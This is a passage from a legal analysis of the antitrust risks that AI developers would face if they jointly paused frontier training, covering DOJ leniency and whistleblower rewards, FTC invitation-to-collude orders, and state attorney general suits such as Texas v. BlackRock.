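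Type A leniency is for a company that reports before the Division has begun an investigation. Its current directors, officers and employees also escape prosecution if they cooperate. Type B is for a company that reports later or otherwise misses the Type A conditions. It must be the first to qualify, and the Division must decide that leniency would not be unfair to the others. The Division can choose whether to protect Type B employees, so an executive might prefer to report early even if the company would rather wait. Both types require the company to cooperate fully, try to compensate victims and improve its compliance programme.

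A company that applies for leniency too late will usually have to negotiate a plea. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a common policy for companies that report their own crimes, but it doesn't cover the Antitrust Division, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The Division's own rules may change. Wilts (2025), in *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program*, reported that Omeed Assefi expected "material changes" before he left.

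### What the first company saves in damages

Leniency does not stop customers from suing, and a confession gives them a reason to. Congress reduced this problem in the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA). Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on recovery*, a successful applicant that also helps the plaintiffs pays no more than the actual loss on its own sales. The other members of the agreement still owe three times the whole loss, and the plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one of them. An American Antitrust Institute document (2021) describes this as "a very significant reduction in potential liability" that applies to class actions, buyers who sue separately, foreign buyers and claims under state law.

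The applicant's reduction in damages depends on how much it helps the plaintiffs, and Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) notes that courts have not defined precisely how much is enough. In 2013 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused the reduction to a company that had reported a cartel in replacement car lights, because it had helped the plaintiffs too late. An applicant must still pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. Under the U.S. Code, the reduction also does not apply when states sue for their own losses, so a state agency that had bought AI subscriptions could still claim triple damages from the applicant.

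The reduction applies only to conduct that the leniency agreement covers. If a developer got leniency for a secret promise not to hire its rivals' researchers, subscribers who sued over the pause could probably still claim triple damages from the developer. They might also support their case with the documents it gave prosecutors.

An example with invented figures shows how strong the incentive to report can be. Four developers with equal sales make an agreement that costs their customers $200 million, and the customers win in court. Trebling raises the damages to $600 million, or $150 million each if the four split it equally. If one of them had reported first and met all the conditions, it would pay only $50 million, the actual loss on its own quarter of the sales. The other three would owe the remaining $550 million, about $183 million each. The customers get $600 million either way, so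 the other three pay the $100 million that the first company saves.

Before the customers sue, each developer has to decide whether to stay in the agreement or report it. If a report would make the customers certain to win, and a developer is sure that the others will stay silent, reporting costs it $50 million. Staying has an expected cost of $150 million multiplied by the chance that the customers win without a report. Reporting is cheaper only if that chance is above one in three.

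A developer has more reason to report the pause if it fears that another developer will. If customers have a 10 per cent chance of winning without inside help, a developer is better off reporting first when it thinks the chance that another will report is above about 21 per cent. Each developer knows that the others can make the same calculation. The calculation leaves out fines, prison and legal fees, which would mostly make reporting more attractive, and the value the developers place on the pause itself.

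All of this assumes that the Division treats the agreement as criminal. If it does not, there is no leniency agreement and no reduction, and the developer that confessed owes the same $150 million as the others. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the choice to report, assuming that the customers obtain the confession and that no other developer will report.

| Chance that the Division treats the pause as criminal | Expected cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of losing anyway exceeds |
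|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | 33% |
| 50% | $100 million | 67% |
| 10% | $140 million | 93% |

An openly announced pause with no side deals is probably closest to the bottom row, while a secret agreement on prices belongs in the top row. In the bottom row, reporting makes sense only for a developer that is nearly certain to lose, and each developer has less reason to fear that the others will report, because they face the same odds. The table somewhat overstates the danger of confessing, because the Division normally keeps leniency applications confidential and a rejected one might never reach the plaintiffs.

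### Employees who report

An individual can also apply for leniency, but only before the Division has begun to investigate. The Division grants leniency once per conspiracy, so an employee who reports first could prevent the employer from getting it.

Since July 2025 the Division has also paid for information, in a programme it runs with the U.S. Postal Service. A whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government collects, if that is at least $1 million. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* announced the first reward in January 2026. EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars, had bought another auction platform whose staff were rigging bids with an outside company, and did not immediately stop them. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the whistleblower received $1 million. If a developer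 paid the maximum ordinary fine of $100 million over a pause, the reward would be $15 million to $30 million.

Publicity about a pause would not rule out a reward. King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by Ryan Tansey, a former Division section chief who helped launch the programme, explains that the information must be new to the government but the conduct need not be. An employee might identify an unknown meeting or explain a coded message. After a pause was announced, an employee at an AI developer could qualify by producing messages that tied it to subscription prices. Several people can share a reward, up to a combined 30 per cent. People who took part in the scheme can also qualify, unless they coerced others or clearly led it.

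Tansey thinks employees probably become ineligible for a reward once their company gets a marker, because the company must then make them cooperate. Employees also can't earn a reward for answering a grand jury subpoena. Both limits encourage people to report early. An employee who first complains inside the company keeps the date of that complaint if they go to the Division within 120 days. A company that learns of secret price talks therefore has little time to decide what to do.

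These rewards depend on a criminal penalty, so an employee who helped the government win a civil injunction against a pause would get no reward. The programme also covers only crimes with some connection to the Postal Service. In the EBLOCK case, it was enough that the conspirators had sent documents by post, but AI companies sell online and sign contracts electronically, so prosecutors might struggle to find even that connection.

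The *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019* (2020) forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass people for reporting antitrust crimes. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports to the federal government or a supervisor, but not reports made only to a journalist or the subscribers' lawyers. A worker who faces retaliation can complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and back pay.

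The act excludes purely civil violations, but it protects a worker who reasonably believes the conduct is criminal, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The law on pauses is unsettled enough that a worker could probably hold that belief reasonably.

### Evidence on leniency and cartels

The Division introduced the modern form of corporate leniency in 1993, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. That increase does not prove that there were fewer cartels, since nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller reasoned that if a policy both exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump and then fall below their earlier level. American cases from 1985 to 2005 showed that pattern. Using a model, Miller estimated that the rate at which cartels form fell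 by 59 per cent and the rate at which the Division detects them rose by 62 per cent. Those estimates depend on the model, because a later drop in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better.

*The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2019) compares countries that adopted leniency at different times. After adoption, convictions rose and the affected companies' profit margins fell, which suggests that leniency weakened some cartels. But companies also bought more of their competitors, apparently as another way to avoid competing. AI developers that could not safely agree to slow down might likewise consider merging, though competition authorities can block mergers.

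In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo had participants act as competing sellers who could collude. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels, but the cartels that formed charged more, partly because members reported cheaters to punish them even though they were fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels, and paying rewards for reporting brought prices down to the competitive level. These results suggest that the new rewards could matter a great deal, although participants in an experiment don't risk their careers or friendships.

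Leniency has become less effective, at least in the United States. A 2022 article on JD Supra describes several years of decline in both fines and the number of companies coming forward. Tansey says the cost of civil suits can make leniency unattractive even with reduced damages. That cost could be very large for a developer facing a nationwide class of subscribers.

Most studies of leniency concern secret agreements to raise prices, and their results do not carry over easily to an announced pause. Leniency helps authorities find cartels, but they would already know about a pause that the developers had published. Leniency could still make the developers wary of adding secret terms or talking too freely in a working group.

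*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) is more relevant to open agreements because it examines Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were legal. It estimates that cartels tended to last once formed, and that almost every industry had one by the end of the period. Companies with no reason to fear prosecution or a confession evidently found it easy to keep cooperating. But the Finnish cartels presumably made money for their members, while a pause could easily cost developers money. Fear of losing ground to rivals might therefore break up a pause long before anybody thought of applying for leniency.

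## Federal Trade Commission orders against coordination and invitations to collude

The FTC can act against a company that has only proposed an agreement to its rivals. A developer that wrote to its rivals suggesting a joint pause could therefore break the law even if every rival refused or never replied. The FTC could do little more than order the developer not to try again.

### Why Section 5 reaches further than the Sherman Act

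Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so it does not cover a refused offer. In February 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the president of Braniff, a rival at Dallas–Fort Worth airport, and said, "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." Braniff's president, who had recorded the call, did not agree, so the Justice Department had to sue for attempted monopolisation instead. An appeals court allowed that case in 1984 because the two airlines together could have monopolised the airport's traffic, which most pairs of competitors could not do in their own markets.

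Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", whether or not anybody agreed to them. In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, explains that Congress deliberately chose language different from the Sherman Act's in 1914, a year after a Senate committee complained that Sherman Act cases were "impossible to predict". The Supreme Court confirmed in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972) that the FTC can condemn conduct that the antitrust laws allow, and repeated the point in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986).

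Appeals courts then set limits. In *Ethyl* (1984), the four makers of lead additives for petrol gave customers early notice of price rises and quoted prices that included delivery, and the two largest promised customers that nobody would get a better price. The FTC did not claim that the companies had agreed on these practices, but held that the practices made it too easy for them to match one another's prices. The Second Circuit threw out the FTC's order. The court held that without even a tacit agreement, the FTC must show something oppressive about the conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. Ethyl had adopted some of the practices when it was the only producer and had no competitor to collude with.

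The Ninth Circuit had already ruled similarly in *Boise Cascade* (1980). Southern plywood makers charged for freight as if their wood came from the Pacific Northwest. The court held that, without an agreement, the FTC had to prove the practice had actually affected prices. The same year, the Second Circuit refused to let the FTC tell a publisher of airline timetables how to list small carriers. A company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so an AI developer could probably choose one of these two courts.

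These rulings would protect a developer that only watched its rivals and slowed down when they did. They would give less protection to a developer that asked its rivals to restrain trade, because the request itself is evidence of purpose.

The FTC has also changed how it interprets Section 5. In 2015 it said it would use a framework similar to the rule of reason, as JD Supra recounts. The FTC (2021) withdrew that statement because it thought the framework had constrained enforcement. In November 2022 it issued a broader statement, which Caseria and Levarlet call a "broad but vague warning" in *FTC Policy Statement on the Scope of Unfair Methods of Competition*. Under the 2022 statement, the FTC need not prove that unfair conduct has already harmed anybody if the conduct tends to harm competition. The statement lists invitations to collude as an example of such conduct.

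The status of the 2022 statement in late 2026 is unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), published in April, still proposed a replacement, which suggests the FTC had not yet adopted one. Under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has mostly defended its coordination cases with ordinary Sherman Act and merger precedents. But the theory about invitations to collude does not depend on the 2022 statement, because the FTC had already been using the theory for thirty years when it issued the statement.

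### What executives said and what the FTC ordered

The Federal Trade Commission issued its first order against an invitation to collude in 1992, in a case involving a maker of trailer parts. Companies have nearly always settled these cases, and no appeals court has reviewed such an order.

The *Valassis* case (2006) is the most useful for AI developers because the invitation was public. Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers, and they had been in a price war for three years. In July 2004 Valassis's chief executive, knowing that News America would be listening, told stock analysts on a conference call that the company would give up its goal of half the market. It would defend its own customers and quote News America's customers no less than prices he named. He said the price war would resume if News America kept pursuing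 Valassis's customers.

The FTC alleged that Valassis's chief executive had offered a truce. Investors might need to know that a company planned to raise prices, but the FTC saw no business reason to give them as much detail as he did. The order barred Valassis from inviting competitors to fix prices or divide customers, but still allowed it to make the disclosures that securities law requires.

The FTC alleged that U-Haul, the largest American company renting trucks to people moving house, invited its competitor Budget to raise prices through both private and public messages. According to the FTC, U-Haul's chairman, Edward Shoen, told regional managers to raise their rates and then let Budget's local managers know that they should follow. On a conference call in February 2008, he said that U-Haul was trying to lead prices upward, would wait a while longer for Budget, and could live with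 a small difference in price. In 2010, U-Haul accepted a 20-year order against such invitations. Neither company paid anything to the government, and neither admitted breaking the law.

Stone Container, which made the heavy paper used in cardboard boxes, settled with the FTC in 1998 over a plan to limit output. After a price increase failed in 1993, the company decided that the industry had too much stock. It suspended production at its own mills, asked competitors how much stock they could spare, and bought some of it. Stone was free to close its own mills, but the FTC treated Stone's public statements and private calls to competitors about the plan as an invitation to raise prices together.

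In May 2024, as Exxon was buying Pioneer, a Texas oil producer, the FTC accused Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, of using public statements, meetings and messages to encourage producers to hold back oil. Exxon agreed to keep him off its board. Commissioner Ferguson, then in the minority, voted against the order. The FTC cancelled it in July 2025 because the complaint had not explained how the merger itself would harm competition. That reason leaves open whether Sheffield's statements could have violated Section 5 on their own.

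### Whether an essay urging a slowdown is an invitation

Making a proposal public would not protect a developer, as the Valassis case shows. Like Valassis, an AI executive who asks the industry to slow down knows that competitors will read the request. The FTC could challenge the invitation even if the subscribers failed to prove that anyone accepted it.

But Amodei's September essay lacks most of what made Valassis's call a proposal, since he named no limits, dates, or consequences if competitors refused. He also addressed the public and the government and asked for a waiver, and inviting competitors to cooperate if the government permits it is quite different from inviting them to cooperate now. Under *Ethyl*, he could point to an independent reason for publishing, since a company may try to change public policy.

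Anthropic's conditional offer in June is closer in form to an invitation to collude, since it resembles "we will if you will". But it too had no dates or limits, and it depended on a verification method that did not exist. The FTC would have a weak case based on either essay.

The FTC would also have to show that the invitation was to do something unlawful. The companies in the earlier cases wanted to raise prices or avoid competing for customers, which nobody seriously defends. The legality of a joint pause is disputed. If courts would judge a pause under the rule of reason, the FTC might have to analyse the market before it could call the proposal unfair, which would remove the main advantage of these cases, their simplicity.

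A private message would be more dangerous. Suppose one laboratory's chief executive wrote to another, "We will cap our next training run until March if you cap yours." That message contains a limit, a date and a condition, and it is addressed only to a competitor. The recipient could forward it to the FTC without replying. The working group that the subscribers describe is therefore a more likely source of evidence than its members' publications. Developers could reduce the risk by sending their proposals to a government body and letting officials approach the other developers.

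### The truck makers' agreement with California

The FTC has acted in two recent matters against competitors who said they were serving the public. The first concerned diesel trucks. Between 2020 and 2023 the California Air Resources Board issued three sets of rules that required manufacturers to sell more zero-emission trucks and cut pollution from ordinary ones. In July 2023 four companies that make about 99 per cent of heavy trucks in the United States signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the board. They promised to follow the rules, with some modifications, even if a court ruled that California had no authority to impose them. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump removed the federal permission that the rules needed.

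The FTC closed its investigation that August after the companies gave written undertakings. Its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) describes the partnership as an agreement among nearly all the competitors in a market to cap sales of some products, and says antitrust law takes the "dimmest possible view" of such agreements. A state can sometimes shield companies from antitrust law by regulating them itself, but the FTC doubted that this protection applied. All the manufacturers had signed one document, so one might have tried to enforce it against another. They had also promised to obey rules that the state could not lawfully impose, which put the restriction beyond the control of California's voters. FTC staff called this promise the "Dead Hand Provision".

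The four companies promised never to enforce the partnership against one another and to decide independently which trucks to sell. They also promised not to sign two kinds of agreement with a state: one that restricts output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it, and one that binds them even if the state lacks authority. Daimler Truck North America (2025) further promised not to try to sign either kind. It agreed to report within 60 days and then confirm its compliance every year for seven years. It denied that the partnership had affected prices or supply, and said the partnership had allowed it to sell diesel trucks that California's rules would otherwise have kept off the market.

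The truck makers' undertakings suggest how an AI developer might word an agreement with a state. A pause that only the state could enforce, and that ended if the state lost its authority, would avoid the two features that troubled the FTC most. The FTC did not promise to accept such an agreement, and it warned that it would intervene when companies and a state jointly reduce competition outside normal regulation, especially if the state's authority is doubtful. A pause in which developers inspect and penalise one another would have the same cross-enforcement that the truck makers gave up, whether or not a state signed the agreement.

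Ferguson (2025) went further than the agency's joint statement in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, writing that environmental, social and governance goals "can never justify unlawful collusion" and citing the Supreme Court's ruling against the Washington trial lawyers. He accepted that some of the companies' decisions may have been well meant, "although I doubt it". He also recalled warning in 2024 that competitors allowed to coordinate on the environment would not stop there. His reasoning does not depend on which goal the companies choose, so it would also apply to AI safety.

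### The advertising agencies' safety standards

The other matter began in December 2024, when Omnicom, an advertising group, agreed to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, a deal that would cut the number of major global groups from six to five. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) states that the groups appeared to have coordinated, through industry associations, to refuse to advertise on certain websites. Under the FTC's theory, having fewer competitors would make it easier for them to monitor and punish any group that deviated.

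The FTC allowed the merger on conditions that last ten years. Omnicom may not steer clients' advertising according to a publisher's political views, refuse a client's request to advertise with a publisher because of those views, or turn away clients because of the clients' own political views. It also may not use lists that exclude publishers on political grounds unless a client asks for one. These terms cover Omnicom's own decisions as well as its agreements with others. The FTC approved the final order in September 2025 and added a compliance monitor.

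In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) accused them of violating Section 1 and Section 5 by adopting a common "Brand Safety Floor" in 2018 and later extending it to "misinformation". A brand-safety standard keeps a company's advertisements away from content that might embarrass the company. The FTC argued that each agency would otherwise have developed its own standard, and that clients lost cheaper or better ones as a result. It quoted an industry document's claim that the agencies "collaborate not compete on safety", and alleged that the six groups controlled 52 per cent of American media buying.

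Much of this theory would apply to a pause. The FTC wrote that each agency could rely on its competitors to impose the same trade-offs on their customers, and developers give nearly the same reason for wanting to slow down together. The FTC also called a shared brand safety standard an illegal agreement, so the theory could threaten cooperation milder than a pause. But brand safety protects advertisers' reputations, and the FTC alleged that one organiser had shaped the standard to deny revenue to a particular website, Breitbart. A standard that independent experts wrote to prevent the misuse of AI models would be easier to defend.

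All three groups settled on the day the FTC sued, and the court approved the orders. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media business, bars agreements with rival agencies that restrict advertising with publishers over their news or political content. It also bars attempts to make such agreements, so a proposal would breach the order even if no rival answered it. WPP must employ a monitor for five years, file reports and help the FTC in related cases. According to the FTC, Havas, the last of the six, accepted a similar order after the FTC sued it in June.

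The alleged scheme had partly ended before the FTC acted, when the industry body that ran the standard dissolved in August 2024. But the FTC argued that the agencies could easily revive it, and cited an email about waiting to see where "the political chips fall". Developers that abandoned a pause might therefore still face an order, especially if they kept meeting.

These settlements are better evidence of what the FTC will attempt than of what judges will accept, because no court tested the claims and WPP admitted nothing. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports that a separate US lawsuit over the alleged boycott had failed the month before. A single commissioner's vote can be enough to start such a case. According to the FTC's announcement, the commissioners approved this one by a vote of 1–0, with one member recused.

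### Orders, penalties and money

The FTC can try a case before its own administrative judge, after which the commissioners may issue an order that the company can appeal, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. Neither route leads to a fine for a first violation of Section 5. A company that breaks an administrative order faces civil penalties, which in 2025 were up to $53,088 per violation. Each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. Breaking a court order can be contempt. WPP agreed that the FTC need only show that a breach is more likely than not, which is easier than meeting the usual standard for civil contempt.

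For decades the FTC also used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions, to make companies give up their gains. In 2015 it obtained $1.2 billion this way from the drug maker that owned Cephalon, over payments that had delayed generic competition. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a challenge by the payday lender Scott Tucker to an order to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize the FTC to collect money. Section 19 still allows refunds in some consumer-protection cases, but it does not cover unfair methods of competition.

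An AI developer could therefore face an FTC order over a pause without owing subscribers anything. The FTC might get money if it could frame the case as deception, for instance if a developer kept advertising rapid improvement after secretly agreeing to slow down. That argument would be much weaker if the pause had been announced openly.

Subscribers cannot sue under Section 5, and they cannot claim treble damages for a violation of it because the Clayton Act's definition of "the antitrust laws" leaves out the FTC Act. Some state laws let customers sue over the same conduct. After the U-Haul order, a customer sued the company under a Massachusetts consumer statute that follows the FTC's interpretation of unfair competition. In *Liu v. Amerco* (2012), the First Circuit let her suit proceed because she had plausibly alleged that the invitation raised the price she paid. An unanswered proposal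 can therefore lead to a damages claim in a state with such a law, but the customer must still prove a loss, and a proposal to pause that competitors ignored would probably delay nothing.

### Ferguson on AI developers

The FTC's leaders have been pleased with competition between model developers. In June 2025 Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, called the field "a competition enthusiast's paradise". In *Antitrust and AI* (2025), she also expected pressure to consolidate, because models are expensive to build and investors would eventually tire of losses. Ferguson was more positive still in August 2026, when he called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw greater risks in chips, power and construction, where companies with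 existing monopolies might squeeze the developers. Asked whether four or five laboratories were enough, he declined to give a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

A month later, on 15 September, Ferguson questioned the developers' motives. Speaking at Georgetown University three days after Amodei's essay, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors, and said everyone should be "deeply suspicious". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president sets federal AI policy.

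Asking for safety rules or an antitrust exemption is lawful, and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of making an agreement. His suspicion is reasonable, because costly safety rules can keep small companies out while an exemption lets the large ones coordinate. It applies less well to a pause at the frontier, which would give smaller developers time to catch up unless the rules stopped them too. But a commission that doubts the companies' sincerity is unlikely to assume good motives behind a private proposal to slow down, even while it and the Justice Department conduct a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration.

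## Suits by state attorneys general

Even if federal officials took no action against the developers, state attorneys general could seek damages, which an FTC order cannot provide, and under some state laws they could bring criminal charges.

### The powers states have

The states' main way of recovering damages is Section 4C of the Clayton Act, which lets an attorney general sue for treble damages on behalf of people in the state who lost money through a violation of the Sherman Act. Congress added it in 1976, reversing the result of a 1973 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that California could not recover damages for residents who had overpaid for snack foods.

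A suit under Section 4C has some advantages over the subscribers' class action. An attorney general does not need a judge to certify a class, although residents must get notice and a chance to opt out. OpenAI's terms of use send most customer disputes to individual arbitration, but a state never agreed to those terms, and courts have generally not held states to such clauses. But Section 4C covers only individuals, so a company that buys AI subscriptions for its staff would have to sue for itself. A state also cannot collect damages that residents have already won elsewhere, so a large award to the subscribers in California would leave less for the states.

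A state can seek an injunction under Section 16 of the Clayton Act, as private plaintiffs do, even if it is not a customer. In *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1945), the Supreme Court let Georgia sue a group of railroads over freight rates that the state said were holding back its economy. But in *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972), the Court refused to allow treble damages for injury to a state's general economy. If Ohio believed that a pause was slowing its growth, it could ask a judge to end the pause, but it could not recover damages for the lost growth.

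States also buy AI services for their agencies and universities, and they can claim three times what they overpaid. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Georgia v. Evans* (1942), when Georgia sued asphalt sellers for fixing prices. These claims would be much smaller than those of millions of residents, but the state could use its own contracts and invoices to prove them.

Most states have their own antitrust statutes, which matter most to people who use a model through another company's product. Federal law generally limits damages to those who bought directly from a member of the conspiracy. A programmer who pays for a coding tool built on Claude buys from the toolmaker, not Anthropic. More than half the states let such indirect buyers recover damages, and the Supreme Court upheld those laws in *California v. ARC America* (1989).

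California's Cartwright Act is the most important state statute here because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. Violators can go to prison for up to three years. In 2025 the legislature raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under another 2025 law, plaintiffs suing under the Act no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. Alleging such facts would be the hardest part of any case built on the September statements. Federal judges apply their own standard to complaints, so a plaintiff would get the full benefit of this change only in a California court.

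States can often add claims under consumer-protection laws. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges may count each customer as a separate violation. If the developers had a million paying customers in California, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, though courts seldom award anything near that.

### Where states can sue

The panel of federal judges that sent the states' smog cases to Los Angeles still combines similar lawsuits for the stages before trial. It could never do this to the federal government's antitrust cases, and in December 2022 Congress exempted the states' antitrust cases too, through the State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act. The panel had earlier sent a Texas-led suit against Google over online advertising to New York, where private plaintiffs had similar cases. It sent the suit back to Texas in 2023.

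In June 2025 the Texas judge in that case ruled that most of the states could have a jury decide whether they were entitled to civil penalties under their deceptive-practices laws, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*. A judge decides a suit that seeks only an injunction. By asking for penalties, an attorney general could therefore have a local jury hear the case over a pause, and that jury might be more sympathetic to the developers' fears than a judge who has to follow the precedent in the engineers' case.

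The developers sell subscriptions in every state, so an attorney general could sue at home instead of joining the subscribers in California. The developers could ask a judge to move the case for convenience, but they would have to justify the move under the ordinary rules. If a Texas case stayed in Texas, appeals would go to the Fifth Circuit instead of the Ninth, and the developers might have to defend the same conduct in two places under two sets of precedents.

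A state can also avoid federal court. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), which arose from the flat-screen cartel, the Supreme Court held that the defendants could not use the federal law on mass lawsuits to move a state's own suit on behalf of its residents out of state court. In November 2024 Nebraska sued several truck makers and an industry association in a Nebraska court, under Nebraska's antitrust law, over the truck makers' agreement with California on cleaner vehicles. The FTC later investigated the same agreement. Two trade groups, for energy marketers and ethanol producers, joined Nebraska's suit, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC and DOJ Weigh In on the Applicability of Antitrust Laws* (2025). AI developers who negotiated a pause with one state could likewise be sued in another, whatever immunity the first state's involvement gave them.

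### When federal officials settle or decline to sue

A state can challenge an agreement even if the federal government has decided to tolerate it. In 1988 the FTC approved a merger of two supermarket companies in California on the condition that they sell some stores. California sued the next day, and in *California v. American Stores* (1990) the Supreme Court held that a judge could order the merged company to break up.

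In a recent example, the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, in early 2026, on terms that critics thought too generous. As Semafor reported, a group of states continued without the department, and in April a federal jury found that Live Nation had broken antimonopoly law. Omeed Assefi, then the Antitrust Division's acting head, had said he was "very proud" of the settlement, but he called the verdict "a great and historic outcome" and said consumers would benefit once it led to enforceable remedies.

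The Live Nation verdict shows that states can win at trial without federal help, but federal lawyers had already investigated and filed that case. The Clayton Act requires the Justice Department to give states its relevant files on request, as far as the law permits. If the department never investigated a pause, the states would have to investigate it themselves. Live Nation was also mainly about one company's dominance, so the states did not have to prove that rivals had agreed to hold back.

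Federal approval of a pause would be a bigger obstacle to a state's suit than the federal government taking no position. When several states sued to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, a New York judge ruled against them in 2020 and gave some weight to the federal agencies' decision to allow the merger with conditions. If the Justice Department had studied an AI pause and found it harmless, a judge would not have to agree, but the states would have to explain why the department was wrong.

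### Texas v. BlackRock

The state case most like a challenge to an AI pause is a suit about coal that Texas and ten other states brought in November 2024 against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest investment managers. Two more states joined in January 2025. The managers were among the biggest shareholders in nine coal producers, and together they owned about 25 to 34 per cent of each of seven of those producers.

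All three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members promised to work towards net-zero greenhouse-gas emissions from their investments by 2050. BlackRock and State Street also joined Climate Action 100+, a similar group. The states say that the managers then voted against directors or met executives to press the coal companies to cut emissions, and that a coal company cannot realistically do so without mining less. Between 2019 and 2022 the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5 per cent while the nine companies' output fell by 19.2 per cent. Privately owned producers of one type of coal from Wyoming and Montana increased their output over the same period. The states claim that the managers profited while households paid more for electricity.

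The states sued under Section 1, under their own antitrust and consumer laws, and under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids a company to hold or use another company's shares in ways that may substantially reduce competition. Section 7 exempts investors who buy shares only as an investment. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states, the first time the agencies had formally told a federal court how antitrust law applies to investors who own shares in competing companies. The agencies argued that investors lose the exemption if they use their shares to push competing companies to cut output.

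Arnold & Porter report that, on the Section 1 claim, the agencies relied on *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema case that also helps the subscribers suing the AI developers. But the agencies also had a political reason to support the coal case. They linked their statement to President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, and the FTC described the managers' alleged conduct as part of "an unlawful left-wing ideological scheme". We can therefore infer little from their position in that case about whether they would support a suit over AI.

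### The ruling on the managers' motion to dismiss

In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let nearly all of the case proceed. He considered it "a close call" whether the managers had agreed with one another. The states had no direct evidence of an agreement, because a manager that signs a climate pledge makes a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories. But BlackRock and Vanguard had joined Net Zero Asset Managers on the same day, and State Street had joined a few weeks later. All three had publicly endorsed its goals and used their influence with the coal companies.

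Kernodle found three further signs of an agreement. The managers shared a moral motive, to limit climate change, and a financial one, since their coal shares did well when prices rose. The states also said that the managers had pressed the coal companies to disclose their production plans. Kernodle added that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations". The managers had not all done the same things to the same extent, but he held that members of a conspiracy do not have to participate equally.

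The managers compared the climate groups to an ordinary trade association. Kernodle disagreed, relying on an earlier case in which an association let manufacturers put its logo on products that met a quality standard but left them free to sell products without it. The climate groups, by contrast, asked their members for commitments, and their goals threatened the whole coal industry, not only products that failed a test. An AI safety label would be permitted under that distinction, but a general halt to training probably would not.

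The states also brought a claim about the disclosures, and Kernodle allowed it to proceed. They alleged that each coal company could use its competitors' climate reports to work out how much coal those competitors planned to mine. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but they are most suspicious when competitors learn one another's current or future plans. Developers in a verified pause would have to share information about future training runs, so a state could challenge that sharing even if it failed to prove an agreement to slow down.

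### Vanguard's settlement and the remaining case

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting that it broke the law. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it paid $29.5 million, an average of about $2.3 million per state. For five years it may not urge any company to reduce carbon emissions or belong to an organisation that advocates specific limits on output or emissions. A judge might have hesitated to order some of these terms, since a company can lawfully join an organisation that argues for lower emissions. A state that settled with an AI developer might similarly require the developer to leave any group that recommends limits on training.

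Vanguard also agreed to give the states internal documents and let them question up to three current or former employees, which should help them against BlackRock and State Street. The states could use that help because Kernodle found no direct evidence of an agreement in their complaint. A developer that settled early could likewise give plaintiffs the emails they would need against the others, without applying for leniency or confessing to a crime.

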